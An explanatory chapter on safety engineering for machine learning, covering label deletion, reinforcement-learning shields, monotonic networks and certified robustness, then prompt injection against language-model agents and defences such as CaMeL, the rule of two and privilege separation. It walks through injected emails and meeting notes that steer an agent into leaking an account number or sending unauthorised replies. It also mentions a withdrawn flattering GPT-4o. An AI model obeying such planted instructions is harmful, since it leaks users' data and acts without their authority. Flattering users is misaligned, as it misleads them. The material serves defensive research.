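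The rule also doesn't prevent all of the harm. The labels on Alciné's photos caused offence because they described people as animals, and a model can do that with other words. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes tests of Google Vision, a separate image-labelling service. The service applied the label "Mammals" to a picture of cartoon characters with dark skin, but not to a similar picture of characters with lighter skin. For most of the other cartoon characters he tried, darkening the skin made the service label the character an animal. Cartoons are unusual inputs, and these were not tests of Google Photos. Still, a developer who wanted to rule out the whole class of failure would have to delete "animal" and "mammal" too, and users could no longer search for their pets by those words.

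Deleting the word did not change what the model had learned. When New York Times reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, another of the company's image tools, it did not name the animal, but it returned photos of other gorillas. They also reported that, years after the original error, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Removing the word from Photos had not prevented this error, which Google corrected before release.

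Google used a milder rule for the label "gun". In 2020, AlgorithmWatch found that Google's software labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but labelled it "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. Google kept the label but began to show it only when the software's confidence was high.

This preserves the function, but it relies on the model's own confidence. Varshney (2016) explains in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that a classifier is usually least confident about inputs near the boundary between two categories, but the position of that boundary is largely arbitrary where the classifier has seen few training examples. It can therefore be confident about an input far from the boundary and still misclassify it. If the training data contain few dark-skinned hands, for example, a high confidence score for a picture of one is weak evidence that the classification is correct.

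### Overriding an action

Deleting an output works if it is harmful in almost any context, but "move left" is harmful for a robot arm only when somebody is standing on the left. A *run-time bound* handles such cases with a simple component that compares each proposed action with the current situation and replaces any action that would take the system out of a set of safe states.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, uses an example from Leveson to explain why bounding a model's outputs and actions can work better than improving the model. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure and the explosion is worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even in a tank with thin walls. The chapter recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and putting the safety mechanisms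 around it.

The Therac-25's final safety circuit was a bound of this kind, and acting after one excessive pulse was soon enough. A car heading for a cliff has to start braking long before the edge, so a bound for a moving machine has to account for where the machine is heading.

#### How a shield works

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a component called a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions during and after training (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). In one example, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open.

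Engineers and their software build and use the shield in five steps:

1. The engineers write a *safety specification*. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.
2. They write a model of the environment, which here consists of the limits on the flows. They can leave out how energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.
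3. A program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always chooses the worst flow that the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the specification forever.
4. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another of those states.
5. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. In another version, the shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses.

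Once the controller opens the valve, water flows in for at least three seconds, which may add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank contains at least 4. The game for this tank has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second.

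Shielding doesn't require anyone to inspect the agent's internals. Alshiekh and colleagues used the same method with agents that stored their experience in a table and with agents that used deep neural networks. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still hitting walls at the end of the experiment.

#### A small grid

The tank's shield assumes the worst at every step. On slippery ground, where any step might end badly, such a shield would have nothing left to permit. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that uses probabilities. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

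$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of an accident that any sequence of later choices can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

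Suppose a robot is one step from the exit of a corridor that is two squares wide, with lava along one side. In each square it can move forward or sideways. Each move goes as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot slides one square towards the lava.

| Robot's square | Move | Possible results | Risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Far from lava | Forward | 90% exit, 10% slides to the near square | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
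| Far from lava | Sideways | Ends in the near square either way | 0.1 |
| Next to lava | Forward | 90% exit, 10% lava | 0.1 |
| Next to lava | Sideways | 90% far square, 10% lava | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets a robot in the far square go forward but not step towards the lava. In the near square both moves exceed the threshold, so the shield falls back on going forward, which is slightly less dangerous than retreating.

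Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a larger grid with the same 10% chance of slipping, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards, but they kept falling into the lava throughout training. A developer who looked only at the rewards might have thought the unshielded agents had learned to be safe.

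#### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can break its specification only if the environment does something the model of it excludes. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and overflow the tank. In the corridor, if the floor is wetter than the engineers assumed and the robot slips 30% of the time, the real risk of going forward from the far square is 0.09. The shield would still calculate 0.01 and permit the move, even if the robot could take a safer route.

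Correct sensing matters just as much. If a camera places the robot in the far square when the robot is next to the lava, going forward is ten times as dangerous as the shield calculates. The early experiments avoided this problem because the shields got exact information from the simulators.

Engineers also need to know how to write the model. According to Pranger and Könighofer, this takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack, which is one reason few of them use shields even though the theory is well developed. Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

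The system also needs a good alternative to the actions it blocks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a test with a simulated hopping robot in which the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe and earned the maximum reward for staying upright, but only because the backup controller was in charge the whole time. A shield that intervenes this often is safe but not useful, because the learned component contributes nothing.

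A shield can also hide faults, as the Therac-20's circuits did. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

#### A shield on a robot arm

Robots that work in kitchens can't look up where everything is in a simulator. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a shield to a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, without changing the model itself. The model proposes several movements at a time, and the shield predicts where the gripper and anything it is carrying will be after each one. The robot carries out the movements in order and stops before the first that would bring it too close to an obstacle. If that is the first movement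 proposed, the robot backs away and looks again.

The shield worked much better than extra training. After training on 19,664 demonstrations of safe behaviour, the model still broke the safety constraints in 52.6% of 900 test episodes, down from 71.1%. Adding the shield to the trained model reduced the figure to 6.1%.

About one episode in 16 still included a violation, so the shield falls far short of the guarantee that the water tank had. One weakness is that the shield itself depends on learned models. A robot has to touch the cup it is picking up, so the shield has to exempt the points in the camera image that belong to the cup. One model identifies the target from the instruction, and another finds it in the image. If they label a person's finger as part of the cup, the shield stops treating the finger as an obstacle. Wang and colleagues made the shield treat anything the models can't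 identify as an obstacle, but this doesn't help when the models identify something incorrectly.

The prediction of the arm's movement is also an approximation, but an engineer can test it by comparing predicted with actual positions. This is much easier than diagnosing the model, and it doesn't require knowing why the model proposed a dangerous movement.

### Restricting the learned function

Developers can also limit what a model is able to learn. Varshney's 2016 paper applies inherently safe design to machine learning in this way. He wants to eliminate the hazard of a model relying on quirks of its training data that will not hold in use. He proposes using models that people can interpret and excluding features that are not causally related to the outcome.

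The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks had learned a feature that doesn't cause cancer. A model can't rely on ink that never appears in its inputs, whatever random seed its training started from. Excluding ink makes training less underspecified because it rules out some of the bad predictors.

Excluding a feature is easiest when the data come in a table. A bank can delete the column of applicants' postcodes, although other columns, such as their bank branch, may carry much the same information. Ink marks in a photograph can't be deleted this way, so somebody has to notice them and crop or paint over them. Developers also have to know which features are causal. They can learn this from medicine or economics without studying the model, but for many problems nobody knows which features are causal.

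Varshney accepts that such restrictions may reduce accuracy when the test data resemble the training data. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much the data in use will differ from the training data.

An interpretable model might be a short list of rules, or a score that adds points for each symptom. An engineer can inspect such a model, but making it readable doesn't remove any hazard by itself, because someone still has to notice what is wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining a complex model after training doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. For photographs and ordinary language, nobody has built a model that a person can read in full and that performs as well as a large network.

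#### Monotonic models

Sometimes engineers can check one property of a network without understanding the rest. A model is *monotonic* in a feature if increasing that feature, while everything else stays the same, never lowers the output. A bank might require this of income in a model that scores loan applications. If $x$ is the applicant's income and $u$ stands for everything else in the application, the requirement is

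$$f(x + t, u) \ge f(x, u) \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

This ensures that no applicant loses a loan because of a pay rise. Such a failure could otherwise come from a few odd records in the training data, an unlucky random seed or a programming error, and the bank doesn't have to find out which.

One way to guarantee that a higher income never lowers the score is to forbid negative weights on every connection that leads from income to the score, and to use only neurons whose output never falls when their input rises. Raising income then cannot lower the output of any neuron along the way, so it cannot lower the score. An auditor can confirm this by checking the signs of the weights, even if nobody knows what the neurons represent.

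The recipe is more restrictive than the bank needs. The most common kind of neuron, a ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If a network combines ReLUs only with positive weights, its score can rise faster and faster with income but can never level off. Lenders would expect it to level off, since an extra $10,000 matters less to an applicant who is already rich. Designers can use other kinds of neuron or more elaborate constraints, but this makes the check more complicated.

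A monotonic model can still make mistakes, such as refusing too many people or treating two similar applicants differently because of something other than income. Monotonicity also has to match the real relationship between input and output. Raising the dose of a drug helps up to a point and then harms, so forcing a dosing model to be monotonic would build in a dangerous error.

### Proofs against adversarial examples

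An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Safety* describes a traffic-sign detector that classified a stop sign with a few small, carefully placed stickers as a speed-limit sign.

Researchers disagree about why models are so fragile. Some argue that networks respond roughly linearly to each pixel, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. Others think that models learn to use faint patterns in the training images that predict the right label but that people can't see. Another explanation is that the models have too few training examples. Each explanation implies a different remedy. Attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that had worked against earlier attacks.

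Adversarial examples are therefore a good test of whether a proof can take the place of a diagnosis. The property to prove is that small changes never alter the answer. For a model $f$, an input $x$, a measure of distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, it says that

$$d(x, x') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

If this holds for an image, no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee doesn't depend on which explanation of adversarial examples is right.

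#### Verifying the network

One way to prove the property is to bound the network's outputs over every permitted version of the image. A program starts with the range of values each pixel may take and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the current label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

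The calculated ranges are often much wider than the real ones. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2 because it doesn't record that the copies are equal. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove that a large network is robust even when it is.

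The program can avoid the errors by treating each case separately. A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on, and the arithmetic is simple in each case. But 30 neurons that could do either produce up to $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Efficient programs rule out many combinations at once, but the number still grows so fast that exact verification suits small networks, or large networks that developers have trained to be easy to verify.

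#### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each one, asks the network to classify them all and returns the most common answer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than the *certified radius* $R$ can alter the system's answer, where

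$$R = \frac{s}{2}\bigl(z(p_A) - z(p_B)\bigr)$$

and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values of $z$ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The formula works because altering the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network's votes can't change much. In the worst case, a shift of length $r$ lowers $z(p_A)$ by $r/s$ and raises $z(p_B)$ by the same amount. The two values become equal when $r$ reaches $R$.

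The calculation uses only the votes, so the network can be of any size, and nobody has to know how it works. Like the shield around the water tank, this method doesn't require a diagnosis of what causes the failures.

*Safety* estimates that checking the robustness of one prediction often takes as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions, which makes such checks hard to use in a product. More computation also brings diminishing returns, because the system has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. With $s = 0.5$, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence, and a million certify about 2.2.

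The other drawback is lower accuracy. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a system classifies correctly, and *certified accuracy* is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. Certified accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, and it falls as the required radius grows. Stronger noise increases the radius if the votes stay the same, but it also hides detail, so the votes become less decisive and clean accuracy falls. If doubling the noise to $s = 1$ reduced the winning share from 99% to 88%, with all the other votes going to the runner-up, the system would be less accurate and the radius would be about 1.17, almost the same as before.

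#### How much a certificate covers

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. A typical image for a classifier has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by 0.003 before reaching the limit, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. If the attacker instead turned a single black pixel white, the distance would be 1.73, which is outside the certified radius.

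The stickers on the stop sign are much further outside. If stickers cover 1% of the image and change each value there by half the full range, the distance is about 19. Anyone can see stickers, but they are easier to use against a real car than an invisible change to its camera's output.

Developers can choose a different measure of distance, such as one that treats a slightly rotated or blurred sign as close to the original. *Safety* calls this choice the key challenge and sums it up as "Robust against what?" The proof covers changes within the chosen limit even if nobody has thought of them. But developers have to think of rotation, fog, rain on the lens and stickers before they can choose a measure that includes them, so they still need the list of triggers that a design rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

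A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. Google's software might have labeled Alciné a gorilla in every slightly altered version of his photograph, and that wrong label would then have had a large certified radius.

### Harms without a formal statement

The water tank's shield, the constraint on a weight's sign and the certified radius all depend on someone first writing down exactly what must not happen. The proof or override then covers only that statement. This is enough for the tank, where the harm is an overflow, but not for the photo app, where the word "gorilla" was only one form of the harm.

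General-purpose language models make the gap much wider. *Safety* observes that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and that people may not even be able to say what a correct answer is. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, but nobody could have given a verifier a formula for flattery, because the same praise can mislead one user and fairly describe another's work. Nor is there a formula for encouraging a delusion, or for giving advice that is sound in general but dangerous for the person asking.

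Developers can train a second model to judge such cases and block any answer that scores badly. This is useful, but even a proof that no answer exceeds the limit would apply only to the judge's scores. The judge is also a learned system, and a bad answer that it mistakenly scores well will go through.

Some limits on a language model's actions, such as which files it can open and whom it can message, are easier to state exactly than limits on what it writes. These limits can hold even if nobody can define a harmful sentence.

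## Separating instructions from data in language-model agents

A language-model *agent* is a language model with tools that let it read files, run code or send messages on a user's behalf. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In *prompt injection*, someone plants text in an email, web page or document, and the model treats that text as an instruction from its user. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent already has her account number in memory, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web page whose address includes that number. If the model follows it, the website's owner learns the number.

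A developer can decide whether an agent that reads email can also fetch web pages, even though nobody could list everything a harmful email might say.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any outside text, such as an email, as a single sequence. Labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to follow instructions from only one part. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers on prompt injection attacks and defences and traces the vulnerability to this lack of separation.

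Databases once had a similar problem. A website might build a database command by pasting a visitor's name into a line of SQL, the language that databases use. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could change the command. Programmers solved this problem, called *SQL injection*, by switching to parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the name. The database never reads the name as part of the command, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising malicious names.

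The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that this comparison can mislead. SQL's grammar separates commands from data, but a language model has no such boundary. The Centre therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does. OpenAI has called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

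Training does help models resist prompt injection. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tried 22,899 injections on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. All of them had worked against older models in a public contest, but only 649 (2.83%) worked against gpt-5-mini.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in a test on coding agents. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers would succeed 99% of the time with a hundred attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Newer models may do better.

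Filtering out suspicious text doesn't reliably stop prompt injection, because an injection can look like an ordinary message. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent needs that information if it is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely.

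Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. They gave the emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The detectors had little chance of doing better because their input was only the email and did not include what the user had authorised.

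Other defences have seemed effective until attackers adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### The condition behind every injection

Injections vary endlessly in wording, but none can do harm through an agent's tools unless text the attacker controls influences an action with consequences, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. This condition follows from what an injection is, so it also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

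Developers can guard against malicious instructions in untrusted text by keeping that text away from whatever chooses the agent's actions, or by withdrawing dangerous tools once the agent has read it. They can check either measure without understanding the model. For example, if they confirm that an agent has no way to send email, they know that no text it reads can make it send one.

Keeping the agent useful is harder. People connect agents to their email because they want their emails to affect what the agent does.

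### Designs that separate reading from acting

*Privilege separation* means giving the parts of a program different permissions, so that the part exposed to untrusted input can do little damage. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection" the year before, proposed applying this to agents by using two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then tell the software to display the summary without seeing the text itself.

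Willison's design stops an email from adding new actions, but the email can still corrupt a value that a legitimate action uses, such as the address for a reply. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses this too. Its privileged model writes a complete plan from the user's request before the system opens any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries out the plan. Every value has a label recording where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

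The labelling technique, known as *information-flow control*, is decades older than language models. Anything a program computes from a piece of data inherits that data's label, so a summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted. FIDES (Costa and colleagues, 2025) labels data by both trustworthiness and confidentiality, and lets a consequential call proceed only if the decision to make it is based on trusted input. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain in *Twin Agent* that designs of this type can also let a few restricted values through to the privileged model, such as a choice from a fixed list, or a yes or no, which can't hold an attacker's instruction.

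Meta's *rule of two*, also from 2025, needs no labels. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these without supervision. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Dongol points out that Alice's agent leaks nothing if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it can leak her account number if it does both.

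The rule of two reduces the harm an injection can do, but it does not always remove the condition that all injections depend on. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public might still publish something offensive, even if it has no private data to reveal.

### An address in the meeting notes

Suppose Alice asks her agent to send a private budget report to Bob, at the address in their meeting notes. Outsiders who attended the meeting can edit the notes. A system like CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

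1. The privileged model writes a plan to open the notes, find Bob's address and send the report there. It hasn't seen the notes.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels their contents as coming from a file that outsiders can edit.
3. The quarantined model finds Bob's address, which inherits the label.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy. Suppose the policy is that a private document may go only to people on its list of readers. If the address belongs to one of them, the interpreter sends the report. Otherwise it stops, or asks Alice.

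The table compares this with a design that has the same two models but no labels.

| What the notes contain | Two models, no labels | Two models, labels and the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward Alice's inbox | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step | Nothing happens, for the same reason |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker gets the report | The interpreter stops or asks Alice |
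| The address of a colleague who may read the report | The colleague gets it instead of Bob | The colleague gets it instead of Bob |
| Bob's real address, but Bob isn't on the list | Bob gets the report | The interpreter stops or asks Alice |

The labels prevent the theft but not the misdelivery, because the policy specifies who may read the report but not who Bob is. A stricter policy could refuse every address that comes from an untrusted file, but this would block the delivery that Alice asked for as well as the misdelivery.

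This agent has all three properties, so the rule of two would require Alice to approve the message. Permission to send one message is too broad. In an agent that Dongol analyses, the user gives this permission, but an injection can make the model use it to send private data, and the software then refuses the message the user wanted. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, but Alice has to notice if the address on her screen isn't Bob's. An attacker who can measure when messages arrive may also still learn something from the timing.

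### Testing the designs

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat, and 629 attack cases. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures and report no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop. CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text as the unprotected agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

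Hu and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion when they ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It completed 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the unprotected agent. Attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. To save computation, they gave the planning model 3 attempts instead of the usual 10, but they put CaMeL's original result at only about 35%. A less capable model may have more trouble writing a complete plan in advance, in which case the rule should reduce task completion less as models improve.

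#### Isolation in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao measured how much each part of a defence contributes by testing three designs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, against the 649 injections that had worked on a single agent running gpt-5-mini. In the first design, one agent reads the emails and writes a summary but can't send anything, and a second agent can send email but sees only the summary. In the second, a single agent has to put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items. The third combines the two.

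| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, ordinary summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

The first row is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent. This selection makes any defence look somewhat better than it is, because models are partly random and some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 92 successes and 2, since both designs faced the same attacks.

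Zero successes out of 649 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, by the method used earlier for Android's Rust error. That limit applies only to attacks like these, written by people who had never seen the two-agent design. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive the summary.

Such attacks are conceivable because the design doesn't fully remove the shared condition. With the combined defence, some injected content still reached the summary in 63.7% of cases, and the agent that could send email read it there. Cheng and Tsao attribute the zero result to the summary stripping out the persuasive wording, but that protection depends on how the second model reacts. The first agent's inability to send email is the only barrier that doesn't depend on a model.

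Most of the test tasks also asked only for a summary or an answer about the user's emails. A developer could have protected those tasks by removing the sending tool. Cheng and Tsao didn't report how well the separated agents performed when a user wanted to send something.

#### An attacker who knows the defence

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed lists of attacks, just as they had tested the defences that later failed. The team therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and updates them during the task. The attack tried to get that model to permit a harmful call.

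One evaluation of Progent ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, three times on a selection of AgentDojo tasks from three simulated workplaces. Without protection, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. Progent reduced this to 4.2% for ordinary attacks, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The attack did worse after it was adapted to the defence, so the adapted version probably wasn't very good. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful request as routine made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, on one defence. In one of the three workplaces, no attack worked even on the unprotected agent. They also work for a company that builds this type of protection, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The result is more encouraging than those for the twelve earlier defences, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

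With the protection, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent called a language model about 15 times as often per task.

### A proof of failure and a proof of security

Two of the 2026 papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents may always be vulnerable to prompt injections. Dongol proves that a certain type of agent is secure against them, and Isabelle, a proof-checking program, has verified every step of the proof.

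Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is easiest to see in the meeting notes. Imagine two situations in which the notes contain the same address. In the first, Bob wrote it. In the second, an attacker did. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both, it has to send the report with the same probability $p$ in both, so

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{sends to the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1 - p)}_{\text{refuses to send to Bob}} = 1$$

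However it is trained, an agent that falls for only 10% of these attacks must also refuse 90% of the matching legitimate requests.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't show they exist for every system. If the agent can look Bob up in a company directory that outsiders can't edit, it can tell the two situations apart and the theorem no longer applies. The "always" in the title rests on a separate, informal argument that attackers can invent an endless variety of claims, while any verification method covers only some of them.

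Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two possible values of the user's private data, he could also tell them apart by giving the reference agent some input. In other words, injections create no new leaks. If Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar isn't a new leak, but one that obtains her password reset code is.

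The main theorem concerns a *fence*, which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is and whatever the attacker writes. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted program carries it out.
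- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the software that enforces the fence.
- The attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps, and the definition doesn't count what he might learn from the number of messages alone.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the moments at which the model obeys don't depend on private data or on earlier refusals.

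The theorem doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, or tools whose replies an attacker can tailor to the agent's request, such as a search engine the attacker runs. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes Alice's files without revealing anything is outside its scope.

The two theorems don't conflict. In the meeting-notes example, the fence would withdraw the sending tool as soon as the agent opened the notes, so the report would never go out, no matter who had written the address. This is the case $p = 0$ in the equation above, where the agent falls for no attacks and refuses every honest request. Dongol acknowledges that software that denied every call would also count as secure, so developers have to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

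The papers also define failure differently. Without a fence, Alice's plan sends the report to whatever address the notes contain, so an attacker who inserts his own address would get the report even from the reference agent. Dongol's definition therefore doesn't count this as a new leak, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would count it as a successful attack. A developer who relies on relative security has to make sure the plan itself discloses nothing it shouldn't.

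Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments don't contradict Dongol's theorem either. One model repeatedly revised emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that its user hadn't authorised, mostly by inventing evidence of the user's permission. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. But the assistant that read the emails also had the tool for sending replies and decided whether a reply was appropriate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement, but it didn't test designs that separate reading from acting.

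#### Small mistakes in a barrier

Dongol also used the definitions to judge 25 small agents, some of which show how a sensible barrier can fail. One agent reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up its sending tool, so an injection in the email could make it send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent's memory already contains private data, even giving up the tool between the email and the secret is too late, and the agent has to give it up before reading the email.

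Labels can also miss a leak. Suppose the quarantined model reads both an attacker's email and Alice's private notes, and the plan sends the attacker a 1 if the model answers yes and a 0 if it answers no. Neither number is private, so both pass a check of the data labels. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them from the number. Restricting the answer to yes or no keeps instructions out of the plan, but the choice between two permitted actions can still carry information. CaMeL's stricter mode is meant to prevent this by also labelling values according to the conditions that determined them. Dongol hasn't yet analysed that mode.

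### When the data have to decide

Separating instructions from data barely reduces an agent's usefulness when the user's request determines its actions. But many requests depend on what the agent reads, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email turns out to be a meeting request, or following the instructions in a project's configuration file. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call these *context-dependent tasks* and find that most benchmarks leave them out, so a defence that ignores outside text can score well on both security and usefulness. They built a benchmark with five types of context-dependent task and found that none of the eight defences they tested on it was secure, useful and fast at once.

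Software repair is an extreme case, because the description of the fault may come from a stranger. Hu and colleagues added prompt injections to 232 software repair tasks. An unprotected agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the repairs but carried out 97.0% of the attacks. With complete separation, both figures fell to zero, because the agent that could edit the code never received the description of the fault.

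Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, lets the quarantined agent send hints of up to 100 characters to the agent that edits the code. It completed 62.5% of the repairs and resisted all the original attacks, but attacks designed around the hints succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). None of these attacks worked again when the researchers repeated the 11 tasks five times each, but an attacker can also try repeatedly. The hints recover the agent's usefulness by letting some potentially untrusted content reach the editing agent, so security then depends on how well a model and a detector resist short injections.

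A system could instead judge every action in context. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command to delete a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why. Their framework would permit an action only if it serves the user's purpose, comes from an authorised source and respects limits on who may see what. To apply it, the system has to know which text the model was following when it chose the action. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. It amounts to diagnosing the model's behaviour at every step, which separation was supposed to make unnecessary.

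#### Writing the policy

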